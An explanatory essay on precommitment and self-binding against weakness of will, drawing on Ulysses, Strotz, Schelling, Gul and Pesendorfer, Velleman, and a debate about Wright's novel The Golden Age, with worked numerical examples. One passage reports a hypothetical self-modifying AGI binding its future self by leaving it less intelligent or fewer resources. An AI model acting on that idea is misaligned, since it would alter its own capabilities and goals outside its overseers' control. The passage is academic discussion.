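# Should an agent keep the power to override its own future choices? Precommitment against weakness of will

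## What it means to bind one's own later choices

An agent precommits, or binds itself, when it removes one of its own later options, or makes that option less attractive, to keep itself from choosing it. People do this when they hand their car keys to a friend before a party, or put savings where they cannot touch them until a certain date. This looks odd from the standpoint of ordinary rational choice, because an agent that can simply decline an option seems to have no reason to give anything up to remove it. The usual explanation is that the agent does not trust itself to decline when the time comes.

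The standard illustration comes from Book XII of Homer's *Odyssey*. The goddess Circe warns Odysseus, called Ulysses in most of the later literature, that his ship will pass the Sirens, and that anyone who draws near and hears them sing never gets home. She tells him to stop his crew's ears with wax. If he wants to hear the song himself, he may have the men lash him to the mast, but they must bind him tighter if he begs them to untie him. When Ulysses hears the song, he longs to hear more and signals to the men to free him. They row faster, and two of them bind him tighter. Once the ship is out of earshot, the men untie him.

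The story has four parts, and other cases of self-binding may have only some of them. First, Ulysses foresees his lapse, though only on Circe's word, since he has never heard the song. Second, the rope takes away the option of going to the island. Third, because a captain can order his crew to untie him, he also tells them in advance to ignore his later orders. Fourth, he keeps no power to override the restriction. He arranges no secret sign for "this time I have really changed my mind", and if he had, he would presumably have used it. The crew decide when to end the restriction by where the ship is, whatever Ulysses may want.

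Ulysses also gives up less than he might have. Wax in his own ears would have kept him just as safe, but the rope lets him hear the Sirens' song and takes away only his power to act on it.

Ulysses orders his crew to keep him tied to the mast, then orders them to release him when he hears the Sirens. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust. In the poem, the bones of the Sirens' victims show that the first order was right. In most real cases there is no Circe to warn of the danger in advance, and it can be very hard to tell whether the later self is weak or has learned something.

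### Removing an option and putting a price on it

The social theorist Jon Elster made the story the model case of self-binding in his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. *Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek 2007) reports his definition, which is that an agent binds itself when it acts at time 1 so that its options at time 2 are a proper subset of what they would have been without the act, meaning that the act removes at least one option and adds none.

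In Verbeek's version of the Ulysses story, an office worker walks home past a bar called the Sirens, where his friends will call him in. If he does nothing, he will later choose from A, which contains going home and entering the bar. If he takes another street, he will be left with B, which contains only going home.

Elster's definition also requires binding oneself to be easier and less burdensome than taking the preferred action at time 2 unbound. Verbeek objects that this burden has nothing to do with whether the option has gone. He also offers a counterexample to the main clause. Suppose Ulysses goes to an evening lecture so that his friends cannot hail him. He has shut himself out of the bar, but the lecture also gives him new options, so B is not a subset of A. Yet it would be strange to deny that he has bound himself. Both objections seem right, but the definition needs only a small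 repair. It should require the act to take away the option that the agent expects to misuse, whatever other options it adds.

A penalty fits the subset definition less well. Ulysses might leave a large sum with a friend, who may keep it if Ulysses enters the bar, but he can still enter. Elster therefore lists the deposit as a separate technique, one that changes what Ulysses will prefer rather than what he can do. His list also includes hypnosis, or a drug that dulls the attraction. The economist Robert Strotz used a wider notion of precommitment in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), writing that a person may precommit "either irrevocably or by contriving a penalty for his future self". The wider usage is more convenient, and it covers both hard bindings, which make an option unavailable, and soft bindings, which only attach a penalty to it. An agent under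 a soft binding can still choose the option and accept the penalty. This is welcome if a good reason turns up, but the binding fails if the temptation outweighs the penalty.

Strotz found many soft and hard bindings in ordinary life. His examples included savings plans with poor returns, such as insurance policies and Christmas Clubs, and joining the army, which he called "perhaps the supreme device open to most people". He chose to receive his own salary in twelve instalments rather than nine, giving up the interest he could have earned by being paid sooner.

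A resolution, by contrast, leaves the agent's options unchanged. An agent that resolves to walk past the bar forms an intention meant to withstand a later desire. *Ulysses' will* (2012), a paper on self-control, draws the same distinction in psychology, treating external constraint as a proper form of self-control but not of willpower.

### Sixteen on Tuesday or thirty on Wednesday

One reason an agent may expect to go against its own plan is the way it weighs the future, even if nothing impairs its reasoning. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the example of an agent that multiplies the value of any reward by 1/(1+t), where t is the number of days until the reward arrives. A reward today counts in full, a reward tomorrow counts half, and a reward the day after tomorrow counts a third. On Monday the agent learns that on Tuesday it will have to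 choose between 16 paid that day and 30 paid on Wednesday.

| | 16 on Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Judged on Monday | 16 × 1/2 = 8 | 30 × 1/3 = 10 |
| Judged on Tuesday | 16 × 1 = 16 | 30 × 1/2 = 15 |

On Monday the agent prefers waiting for 30 on Wednesday to taking 16 on Tuesday, but on Tuesday it takes the 16. Its preferences are time-inconsistent, since the ranking flips when nothing has changed except that a day has passed. The agent values a unit of money on Tuesday at 1.5 times a unit on Wednesday when it decides on Monday, and at 2 times when it decides on Tuesday. The larger reward is 1.875 times the smaller, which is enough to justify waiting at Monday's ratio but not at Tuesday's.

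Economists' usual formula does not have this effect. It multiplies the value of a reward t days away by δ^t, where δ is a fixed number between zero and one, so each extra day of delay shrinks the value by the same proportion. With δ at 0.6, the agent prefers the 30 on Monday (10.8 against 9.6) and still prefers it on Tuesday (18 against 16). With δ at 0.5, it prefers the 16 on both days. Strotz proved that when the discount depends only on how far off a reward is, an agent that keeps reconsidering will always confirm its earlier plan if and only if the discount rate is constant. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that economists chose the formula for its convenience, and that Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in 1937, stressed how arbitrary its assumptions were.

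Miller and Yampolskiy say the agent in the table is not irrational, at least by economists' definition, because on each day its preferences are complete and free of cycles, and it does what it most prefers. Strotz also saw "nothing patently irrational" in a person at odds with himself over time, provided that he takes the prospect of the conflict into account.

That proviso separates the types of agent in the literature. A naive agent does not foresee the reversal. On Monday it expects to wait for the 30 and sees no need for precautions, and on Tuesday it takes the 16. A sophisticated agent foresees the reversal and plans around it. It knows that it will end up with the 16, worth 8 to it on Monday, unless it binds itself to wait for the 30, worth 10. So on Monday it should be willing to give up anything less than 2, in Monday's values, to have the 16 taken off the table. A soft binding would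 also work. If taking the 16 carries a fine of 2, payable on Tuesday, the 16 is worth only 14 by then, so the agent waits and never pays. A fine of one half is worse than none, because the remaining 15.5 is still more than the 15 that the 30 is worth on Tuesday, so the agent takes the 16 and loses the half.

A sophisticated agent that cannot bind itself has to choose the best plan among those it will actually carry out, which Strotz called consistent planning. Miller and Yampolskiy illustrate the difference between naive and sophisticated agents with a person who would like to play video games today and clean the room tomorrow. The naive person puts off the cleaning every day, always meaning to do it the next. The sophisticated person might clean half the room now, which is consistent planning, or promise a roommate $1,000 if the room is not clean tomorrow, which is a soft binding.

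A resolute agent, to use the philosopher Edward McClennen's term, decides on Monday to wait and then waits on Tuesday, even though the 16 is still on offer and there is no fine for taking it. Philosophers disagree about whether this can be rational, given that on Tuesday the agent would rather have the 16.

### Four reasons to depart from a plan

Preference reversal is only one of the ways a later choice can depart from an earlier plan, and self-binding does not suit all of them. Verbeek's example of walking past a bar helps distinguish them.

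- Weakness of will. Outside the bar Ulysses still judges that he should go home, and goes in anyway. On the standard view, as Verbeek puts it, this is a lapse in rationality.
- Preference reversal. Outside the bar Ulysses really does prefer the bar, as he knew he would. His powers of reasoning are in order, and he has learned nothing new. Strotz was explicit that the reversals he studied came neither from new knowledge nor from an unexpected change of taste.
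- New information. Ulysses discovers something about the evening that he did not know when he made the plan, and that would have changed the plan had he known it.
- Changed values. Verbeek's example is Mark, an 11-year-old who finds girls "totally yucky" and has noticed what happens to slightly older boys. Mark can predict that he too will come to seek girls' company. He would be foolish to bind himself against it now, because what is good for a boy of 11 is not always good for one of 16.

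Ulysses and Mark both foresee a change in what they will want, but according to Verbeek, only Ulysses has grounds to distrust his later judgement. External measures, such as taking the other street, are for an agent that expects to be unable to act on its best reasons. An agent in Mark's position needs no commitment of any kind.

A commitment binds equally well in all four cases, so an agent that binds itself against weakness also keeps itself from acting on whatever it may learn in the meantime. Strotz thought people do not precommit more than they do because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to keep options open as well as to close them.

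### Binding oneself against an opponent

People also give up options to gain bargaining power, which has nothing to do with self-distrust. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He imagined a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and a seller who knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any price above $16,000 would then cost him more than $21,000 in all, so he would rather walk away, and the seller can take $16,000 or nothing.

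This buyer doesn't expect to lapse. He binds himself to change what the seller believes, so the binding has to be visible. Schelling called a binding that the other side cannot see and understand "a needless surrender of flexibility." Ulysses' rope, by contrast, would have held him whether or not the Sirens could see it. In both uses, a restriction that someone else has the authority to cancel is only as firm as that person's unwillingness to cancel it. Schelling noticed that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing.

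Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, calls the two uses of precommitment strategic and nonstrategic. The nonstrategic use, binding oneself against oneself, is the subject here. It also differs from binding other people while claiming to bind oneself. In the preface to his book *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster remarks that Ulysses tied himself to the mast but also put wax in the rowers' ears. He had come to doubt that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making.

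The practice is ancient. Seneca wrote of people who cannot hold their wine and tell their servants to take them away from the party, and of others who order that nobody obey them when they are ill. Strotz and Schelling developed the theory separately in the mid-1950s. Strotz, who opened his article with Ulysses' instructions to his crew, believed that nobody had analysed the problem before, though he credited Samuelson with an allusion to it. In 1993, Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he hit on the idea of commitment in graduate school, while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself. He then saw it in practice during years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. He later applied the same reasoning to what he called self-management, and so reached Strotz's problem by way of bargaining.

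### Why power makes the question harder

The main question is when an agent that expects to choose badly later should remove the bad option now, and when it should keep the option and trust itself. This raises two further questions. Can a single possible moment of weakness justify a permanent restriction? And is wrongly removing an option as easy to correct as wrongly keeping one?

A more powerful agent has more reason to want restraints, because it can do itself greater harm when its will is weak. But it can also undo those restraints more easily, which is a reason to doubt that they will hold. A king who posts guards to stop himself can dismiss them, for example, whereas rope and two sailors were enough to hold Ulysses.

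Miller and Yampolskiy consider an extreme case, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that has broad intellectual ability and may be able to alter itself. If its preferences reverse over time, it could try to bind its later self by leaving that self with less intelligence, fewer resources or worse information, so that deferring to the earlier plan is safer. They warn that a less intelligent later self may make bad decisions, and that the method fails if the later self will face too many different situations for the earlier one to specify in advance what to do in each.

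## Why having fewer options can be better

In the usual theory of rational choice, an agent should never give anything up to remove an option. Suppose an agent that could only go home can now also go to a bar. If it would rather go home, it goes home as before, and if it would rather go to the bar, it is better off. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self-Control and the Theory of Consumption*, trace this to the assumption that an agent values a menu, the set of options from which it will later choose, by the best item on it. Adding an item therefore cannot lower the menu's value.

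The argument that extra options never make an agent worse off needs three premises. The first is that the agent can ignore any option it does not want. The second is that it will choose later by the preferences it has now. The third is that ignoring an option does not itself make the agent worse off, so a salad eaten with a burger in reach is as good as a salad eaten with no burger in the house. The conclusion follows if all three are true, so anyone who thinks self-binding is sometimes rational has to reject at least one. Strotz rejects the second, and Gul and Pesendorfer reject the third. The philosophers Gerald Dworkin and David Velleman describe cases in which other people make an option impossible to ignore, or make the agent worse off for ignoring it.

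### When the later self will choose differently

Strotz described two strategies for an agent that foresees its own reversals. It can precommit or, if it cannot bind itself, use consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan that it will actually carry out. Finding that plan is harder than it sounds, as adding a third day to the earlier example shows. The agent still divides each reward by one plus the number of days until the reward arrives, but it can now take 16 on Tuesday, 30 on Wednesday or 50 on Thursday.

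| | 16 on Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday | 50 on Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged on Monday | 8 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Judged on Tuesday | 16 | 15 | 16.7 |
| Judged on Wednesday | no longer on offer | 30 | 25 |

On Monday the agent wants to wait for the 50. A naive agent turns down the 16 on Tuesday, because the 50 still looks slightly better, but then gives in and takes the 30 on Wednesday. A consistent planner works backwards. On Tuesday it sees that if it waits, it will take the 30 the next day. The 30 is worth only 15 to it on Tuesday, so it takes the 16.

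By Monday's standard, the naive agent ends up with 10 and the consistent planner with 8. Foresight leaves the planner worse off because the planner can predict its lapse but cannot prevent it. If it could bind itself to wait for the 50, it would have 12.5, so on Monday it should be willing to give up anything less than 4.5 for that ability.

It matters which option the agent removes. If it removes only the 16, it will take the 30 on Wednesday, which is worth 10 on Monday. If it removes only the 30, then on Tuesday it compares 16 with 16.7, waits, and gets the 50. The most useful option to remove is therefore one that the consistent planner would never have taken. Someone who watched it take the 16 every time would probably conclude, wrongly, that the 16 was the option to remove.

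Strotz held that, under certainty, an agent always prefers to precommit if it can. He also expected people who precommit to regret it later, at least for the moment, "for otherwise precommitment would have had no purpose". A later self's complaint therefore doesn't show whether the binding was right or mistaken, since an agent that has learned something new would complain too.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, restated Strotz's theory as a theory of choices between menus. In the original two-day example, the menu of 16 and 30 is worth 8 on Monday, the same as the 16 alone, because the agent will not choose the 30. Gul and Pesendorfer generalized this into an axiom that, for an agent of Strotz's kind, combining two menus always gives a menu exactly as good as one of the two. An observer can therefore use the agent's preferences between menus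 to infer what it expects to choose. If the agent prefers the 30 alone to having both options, and finds both no better than the 16 alone, it expects to take the 16.

### When the later self may have a better reason

Expecting one's tastes to change can also be a reason to want more options. Suppose someone must choose a restaurant today for tomorrow's lunch and does not know whether they will feel like salad or soup. Each dish will be worth 10 to them if they feel like it and 4 if they don't, and the two moods are equally likely. A restaurant that serves only one of the dishes is worth 7 on average. A restaurant that serves both is worth 10, because they can order whichever they feel like.

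Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied agents of this kind. For them, a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it, and two menus combined may be strictly better than either one. The economist Sadowski gives Kreps's formula for the value of a menu A as

V(A) = Σ π(s) · max u_s(x),

where s is a possible future taste, π(s) is the weight the agent gives it, and u_s(x) is the value of item x to someone with that taste. The agent finds the best item on the menu for each taste it might have, and adds up the results. A new item cannot lower any of these maxima, so a larger menu is never worse. The same reasoning lies behind the value of waiting to learn something before making a choice that one cannot undo.

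Kreps's agent and Strotz's agent have opposite attitudes to menus, but both expect to choose later by preferences that they may not have now. Kreps's agent judges the later choice by the taste it will have at the time, so if it expects to want soup tomorrow, it makes sure that there will be soup. Strotz's agent judges the later choice by the taste it has today, so if it expects to want a cigarette tomorrow, it may throw the packet away. The two agents differ in whether they accept a predicted desire as a reason, and neither theory explains when they should.

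### When resisting has a price

Strotz's agent wants fewer options because it will give in. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, added an agent that may hold out and still be worse off for having had to. They give each item x two numbers. The first, u(x), is its considered value, which is what it would be worth if it were the only item on the menu. The second, v(x), is how tempting it is at the moment of choice. The value of a menu is then

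max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

with each maximum taken over the whole menu. The agent chooses the item with the highest sum of considered value and temptation, and the most tempting item on the menu sets the amount to subtract. If the agent chooses that very item, its temptation value cancels out and leaves only u. If it chooses something else, it pays the difference in temptation as the cost of self-control.

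Suppose a salad has a considered value of 10 and no temptation value, and a burger has a considered value of 6. The result depends on how tempting the burger is.

| Menu | Burger's v is 3 | Burger's v is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 10 | 10 |
| Burger only | 6 | 6 |
| Both | max(10, 9) − 3 = 7, and the agent eats the salad | max(10, 11) − 5 = 6, and the agent eats the burger |

When the burger's temptation value is 3, the agent resists and eats the salad, but the lunch is worth 3 less to it than the same salad in a restaurant without burgers. When the value is 5, the agent eats the burger, and having the salad on the menu adds nothing to the value of the lunch.

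As the burger's temptation value rises from 0 to 4, the value of the menu falls steadily from 10 to 6, and beyond 4 it stays at 6. An agent that only just resists therefore loses almost as much as one that always gives in. If the model is right, a restriction can help even people who have never lapsed, contrary to a common view, because their record shows only that they have been able to resist, and resisting may have been hard.

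The formula also implies that removing a temptation helps only if the remaining options are less tempting. Suppose the menu also has a cake that is as tempting as the burger, with a v of 3 and a considered value of 5. The menu of all three is worth 7. If the agent removes the burger, the menu is still worth 7, because the cake tempts the agent just as much.

In their 2002 paper, Gul and Pesendorfer apply the model to saving. Each period the consumer is tempted to spend everything within reach, and the difficulty of resisting depends on how much that is. Someone who has 1,000 in an account and spends 100 has to resist spending the other 900. If 800 is locked away and they still spend 100, they have to resist spending only the remaining 100. In the same way, a credit limit can help a person who never reaches it. In standard economics, a limit that nobody reaches has no effect, but in this model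 removing it can change prices and what people consume.

This affects whether an agent should keep the power to override its own restrictions. Suppose it locks the burger in a cupboard and keeps the key. If using the key is quick and easy, the burger is still on the menu, and the menu is worth 7 whether or not the agent opens the cupboard. The lock starts to help when opening it is slow or troublesome enough to make the burger less tempting. If the delay lowers the burger's v to 1, the menu is worth 9.

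### Has the agent changed its mind, or is it tempted?

The two accounts of why an agent wants fewer options disagree about who benefits from the restriction. Gul and Pesendorfer illustrate this with a consumer who can put money into an account that allows withdrawals or into an asset that pays out only later. The consumer chooses the asset because they know they would spend the money early from the account.

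On Strotz's account, locking the money away benefits the earlier self and harms the later self, who would have liked to spend it. On the temptation account, it makes the consumer better off at both times. Spending early is best only once the money is within reach, because resisting would then take too much effort. The observed choices fit both accounts, and Gul and Pesendorfer prove that no finite set of choices can distinguish Strotz's agent from a suitably chosen agent of their own kind. So people's willingness to pay for restrictions does not by itself show whether the restrictions help or harm their later selves.

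Bénabou and Pycia give a third description in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control*. They show that the 2001 formula can equally represent a conflict between a Planner and a Doer within one person, where the conflict itself makes the person worse off. It is safest to treat the formula as a summary of how an agent ranks menus and to leave open what mental process produces the ranking.

The temptation model also leaves out uncertainty about what one will want later. Its axioms imply that two menus combined are never better than the better of the two, which rules out a diner who wants both salad and soup available because they don't know which they will prefer. Such a diner may also be tempted by the burger, in which case the best menu offers salad and soup but no burger. A crude restriction, such as never going out to lunch, removes the soup along with the burger, so whether it is worth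 having depends on how much the diner values keeping the soup as an option and how much they value avoiding the temptation.

Even options that tempt nobody take time to consider, and an agent with little time may do worse with twenty options than with two. Gerald Dworkin made this point in *Is more choice better than less?* (first published in 1982), and psychologists have since looked for the effect, which they call choice overload. Schmidt (2025), in *Do we have too much choice?*, cites a review of 50 studies in which the average effect was virtually zero, with more choice helping in some studies and hurting in others. A later review found that the effect depends on conditions such as time pressure and whether people already know what they like. These findings give little support to a general preference for fewer options, so an agent that removes options needs a reason to remove those ones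 in particular.

### Options that other people make costly

In all these cases the trouble arises within the agent. Dworkin and Velleman were more interested in agents that choose well and would still be better off without the choice. Velleman's *Against the Right to Die*, first published in 1992, borrows Dworkin's example of a night cashier in a convenience store who does not want to be able to open the safe. If he could, he would be right to open it when someone pointed a gun at him, and robbers would come for that reason. As he opens it, he can consistently think that he is doing the right thing and wish that he had never been able to open it.

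Being able to open a safe harms a cashier only because there are robbers, so the blame lies with the circumstances and not with the option. But the cashier cannot abolish robbery, whereas the owner can install a safe that the cashier cannot open. The decision therefore depends on which of the two causes someone can remove, and what they would have to give up to do so. The removal also has to be visible, as with Schelling's bargaining commitments, because a robber who does not know about the new safe will come anyway.

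A dinner invitation raises a different problem, because nobody has behaved badly. Before the invitation, the guest would have been absent without doing anything. Now they must attend or refuse, and refusing may be worse than either attending or never having been asked. A defender of the original argument can reply that the invitation replaced "absent by default" with "attend" and "refuse", and that the claim that more options cannot hurt applies only when all the old options remain.

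This seems correct, and it saves the argument, but it makes the argument much less useful because an offer very often changes the options that were there before. Similarly, in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a salad eaten beside a burger is a different outcome from a salad eaten alone.

The reply about circumstances works best against another of Velleman's examples. A teacher who offers a student extra lessons implies that the student is falling behind, and may damage their confidence so much that they come to need the lessons. The harm comes from what the offer implies, so the option would be harmless if the school offered the lessons to every student.

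Some options create obligations. Velleman observes that people turn down gifts by saying "it would be too much to ask", even though they have not asked for anything. They see that once someone is free to do them a great favour, that person may feel bound to do it. It is hard to call this a defect in the circumstances that needs fixing, because it requires only one person in need and another who can help.

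Velleman uses these examples to argue against a general right to assisted dying. He argues that the right would harm some patients even if patients never made mistakes. People ordinarily take one another's existence as a given, but once a patient has a formal option to die, others may see the patient as choosing to live and expect a justification. Ill people often depend on the company and respect of those around them, who may be bearing the costs of their care. A patient might therefore reasonably choose to die, yet have been best off if nobody had offered the choice. Velleman compares this to duelling in a society obsessed with honour, where refusing a challenge harms a person only while accepting is possible.

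Velleman writes that "our culture" is hostile to lives of dependence, which invites the objection that the fault is in the circumstances. In a more generous society, an offer of help in dying might not be a burden. That does not help a patient who has to answer to the people actually around them, but it shows that the harm is not inevitable. Other patients have strong reasons to want the option, and Velleman thinks that some people are morally entitled to help in dying. He also concedes the philosopher Dan Brock's point that the existing right to refuse treatment can burden patients in the same way. He accepts that harm because, without that right, doctors could treat people against their will. He concludes that the law should at most permit doctors to offer assistance and never require them to.

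Dworkin's criticism of the political philosopher John Rawls is less relevant to self-binding. According to *Dworkin on choice* (Green, 2012), Rawls assumed that people would want the most extensive liberty because they need not use it. Dworkin replied that everyone else gets the same liberty, and one may object to what they do with it. That is a reason to restrict other people, but an agent that gave up only its own liberty would still have to put up with how others use theirs.

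Schmidt offers a general version of the reply about circumstances. Money lets people buy cigarettes, but it would be absurd to cut everyone's income for that reason when one could regulate cigarettes instead. The harm comes from particular options, so it is not a reason to oppose choice in general. This is a good objection to the view that people in rich countries have too much choice, but not to self-binding, which removes particular options. Schmidt even argues that some restrictions increase a person's freedom over a lifetime, because smoking kills up to half of smokers and death removes all the options they would have had.

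In Velleman's cases, unlike cases of temptation, the agent has no reason to distrust its own judgement, but both count against keeping an override. Velleman points out that first asking whether someone wants an offer often doesn't avoid the harm of making it, since being asked whether you want an invitation is as awkward as being invited. An agent that can take back an option it gave up has the same difficulty, because other people can press it to do so. For example, a robber still has reason to threaten a cashier who doesn't know the safe's combination but can get it by telephone.

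## Whether one moment of weakness can justify a permanent restriction

A single lapse would have killed Ulysses, but he knew when he would hear the Sirens and needed to be tied up only until his ship had passed them. An agent that could ruin itself on any day seems to need a permanent restriction. Whether it does depends on how likely it is to lapse and how likely it is to choose the wrong restriction.

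### A world where one rash moment is enough

John C. Wright's science fiction novel *The Golden Age* (2002) describes a danger of this kind. It is set in a far future where nearly everyone is immortal and very rich. Superintelligent machines called Sophotechs will do almost anything an adult asks, including altering the adult's mind. The society's first law is that nobody may forbid a peaceful activity, so people are free to harm themselves as long as they harm no one else.

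Young people must pass tests before they receive these powers. Most people in the community of Phaethon, the hero, wait until they are eighty, but he is about to take the tests five years early. His father, Helion, warns that he will be tempted both to indulge his human weaknesses, which society will gladly feed, and to remove them by abrupt mental surgery. Phaethon replies that he cannot be an adult if he is free to make his own successes but not his own mistakes. Helion thinks "mistake" is too mild a word, because in one rash moment a person can destroy their own free will, memory or judgement, and afterwards nobody may force a cure on them.

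In this world the damage is permanent because the law requires the owner of a damaged mind to consent to its repair. The Sophotechs could presumably repair it, but the owner may no longer be capable of wanting them to. One of Helion's two temptations, cutting out a weakness by surgery, is itself a form of self-binding, since it ensures that the person never acts on that weakness again. Helion counts it among the ways people ruin themselves.

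Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, objected to this imagined society in his essay *Devil's Offers*, published on 25 December 2008. According to a summary reposted by MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Devil's Offers*, the danger is that a single failure of resolve, at any point in a person's life, can lead to a permanent addiction or a bad edit of their own brain. Yudkowsky also objected that even people strong enough to choose correctly every time might not want to have to be so strong at every moment. Gul and Pesendorfer's model makes this objection precise, because in it a person who always resists temptation is still worse off for having to resist.

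Yudkowsky wanted to change what the machines offer instead of having people bind themselves. People might keep the freedom to alter their own minds if they first had to learn the neuroscience and then do the work by hand. He hoped that anyone clever enough to do this would also know better than to try it. The economist Robin Hanson (commenting as Robin_Hanson2 in *All of Robin_Hanson2's Comments + Replies*) doubted that people who can recreate a power from scratch are much more likely to use it well. Another commenter added that learning how to make a change is easier than learning how to fix one that has gone wrong.

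### How likely a single failure is

Yudkowsky's worry about a single failure rests on an argument with four premises.

1. On any day, the agent can do something that would ruin the rest of its life.
2. Nothing can undo the ruin.
3. Each day there is some chance, however small, that the agent will do it, and this chance does not shrink over time.
4. The agent will live for a very long time.

If all four premises are true, the agent will almost certainly ruin itself sooner or later. Justifying a permanent restriction requires a fifth premise, that the restriction's harm to the agent is less than the harm of ruin multiplied by the probability of ruin.

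If the chance of failure on any one day is p, the chance of getting through n days is (1 − p)^n.

| Daily chance of failure | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.6% | practically none | practically none |
| 1 in a million | 96% | 69% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.96% | 99.6% | 96% |

An agent that does the right thing on 9,999 days out of 10,000 is hardly weak-willed, yet it has an even chance of ruining itself within 19 years. This is also why Phaethon's tests can settle so little. A test might expose someone who gives in one time in ten, but it could not distinguish a daily risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in a million, even though over a century the first would probably lead to ruin and the second probably would not.

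The same figures limit how much an agent should give up for a restriction. With a daily risk of 1 in a million, the chance of ruin over 100 years is 3.6%. An agent that goes by expected value should then give up at most 3.6% of what it would lose in ruin, even for a restriction that removes the danger completely. With a daily risk of 1 in 10,000, the limit rises to 97%. So a permanent restriction can be reasonable for one agent and unreasonable for another, even though a single lapse would be equally disastrous for both.

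James Miller, the economist who later wrote with Yampolskiy about time-inconsistent preferences, applied similar reasoning to himself in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He wrote that even if he stayed healthy forever, he would almost certainly have an hour when he was much less rational than he was that day. Since he could do himself great harm in a very short time, he was willing to give up a good deal of freedom for protection.

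### Whether the risk stays the same

The calculation assumes that the risk of failure is the same each day and independent of what happened before, which is unlikely to be true of real weakness. An agent may learn from near misses or form good habits. If its risk starts at 1 in 10,000 a day and halves every ten years, it has about a 59% chance of never failing, however long it lives. But the risk has to fall quickly. If it fell only in inverse proportion to the agent's age, so that it was half as high at 200 as at 100, an immortal agent would still be certain to fail eventually, though it might take an extremely long time. In Wright's world the risk could even rise, because the suppliers of temptations can learn too.

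People also differ in their level of risk. Suppose half of a population has a daily risk of 1 in 10,000 and the other half has no risk. The average is 1 in 20,000, and if everyone had that risk, 16% would remain unharmed after a century. In the mixed population 51% would, nearly all of them from the half with no risk. An agent that has lasted 100 years therefore has some reason to think it belongs to that half.

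However, a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. An agent with a 1 in 12,000 risk of lapsing each day has about a 5% chance of going a century without a lapse, so a clean century does not quite rule that risk out. Yet an agent with that risk would almost certainly lapse within the next thousand years.

Bad days also tend to come together. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, described temporary states in which people do things they later regret, including drowsiness, anger, infatuation, panic and exhilaration after success. Suppose an agent is safe except during a bad spell of 30 days, which comes once in 30,000 days on average, and that on each bad day it has a 10% chance of ruining itself. Its average risk is still 1 in 10,000 a day, but its chance of lasting 100 years is about 31%, compared with 2.6% if the risk were the same every day, mainly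 because it may well go the whole century without a bad spell.

An agent that can tell when a spell of weakness is coming should bind itself for the length of the spell, as Ulysses did, and doesn't need a restriction the rest of the time. The case for a permanent restriction is much stronger when the agent can't tell that a spell is coming until it is too late to act.

### The werewolf contract

Miller pointed out that the people in Wright's novel can already protect themselves by signing what the novel calls a werewolf contract, which appoints someone to keep them, by force if necessary, from addictions and other harmful changes to their own minds. For anyone who has signed, he argued, one moment of weakness is no longer enough. The contract also counts against the second premise, because it lets someone intervene who would otherwise have to stand by.

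Yudkowsky answered that Phaethon refuses to sign out of pride, as his father did. He thought many people are at least that foolish, and that it would be cruel to let them suffer so horribly for it. He also thought the dangerous offers harm Phaethon whatever he does. Before the Sophotechs made them, Phaethon could have been both proud and safe, but now he must either give up his pride or risk a fate worse than death. This complaint resembles Velleman's about the dinner invitation.

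Miller replied that Phaethon cares more about freedom than about pride, and that Yudkowsky's kind of protection would reduce that freedom. But he conceded that many people alive today would badly harm themselves in such a world, and that he would want the Sophotechs to restrain them somewhat. He defended the contract as a great improvement where nobody provides that restraint. The two men also disagreed about whether an earlier self has any right to coerce a later one.

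Phaethon's refusal shows a practical limit to Miller's remedy. The contract protects only people who sign it, and a naive agent sees no reason to sign, so the people in the greatest danger may be the least likely to have one.

### A race between permanent outcomes

Hanson sided with Miller and added that it takes only one moment of "weakness" to approve a protection against all future ones, so it is not clear that the problem is asymmetric. He put "weakness" in quotation marks, perhaps because someone who values freedom as much as Phaethon does would see signing as the weak moment.

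Hanson gave no numbers, but invented ones make his point easier to judge. Suppose that each day an agent may take one of three steps, and the first one it takes is final.

- It ruins itself, with a chance of 0.0001.
- It adopts a sound restriction, which prevents ruin and costs the agent little, with a chance of 0.001.
- It adopts a bad restriction, which locks it into a life that it has good reason not to want, with a chance of 0.0002.

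Wright's novel includes an example of a bad restriction. Orpheus, the richest man in history, has altered his brain so that his values can never change. One commenter compared him to a crusader living in modern Rome.

The daily chances of the three outcomes add up to 0.0013, and the chance that a given outcome comes first is its own daily chance divided by that sum. About 8% of such agents ruin themselves, 77% adopt a sound restriction and 15% adopt a bad one. The first of these outcomes occurs after about two years on average, and within ten years for 99% of agents.

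If none of these agents could bind itself, all of them would eventually ruin themselves. With the power to adopt permanent restrictions, only 8% do, but another 15% become trapped by a bad restriction. An immortal agent is better off with this power even if being trapped is as bad as ruin. If a sound restriction has no downside, a bad one would have to be more than six times as bad as ruin before the agent did better without the power.

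A short-lived agent may do worse if it can bind itself. Over five years, an agent that cannot bind itself has a 17% chance of ruin. An agent that can has a 21% chance of either ruin or a bad restriction. If ruin and a bad restriction are equally bad, an agent benefits from the power to bind itself only if it operates for more than about seven years.

Changing the rates can also change the result a great deal.

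| Daily chances | Ruin | Sound restriction | Bad restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 8% | 77% | 15% |
| Ruin ten times rarer | under 1% | 83% | 17% |
| Sound restrictions ten times rarer | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| All three ten times rarer | 8% | 77% | 15% |

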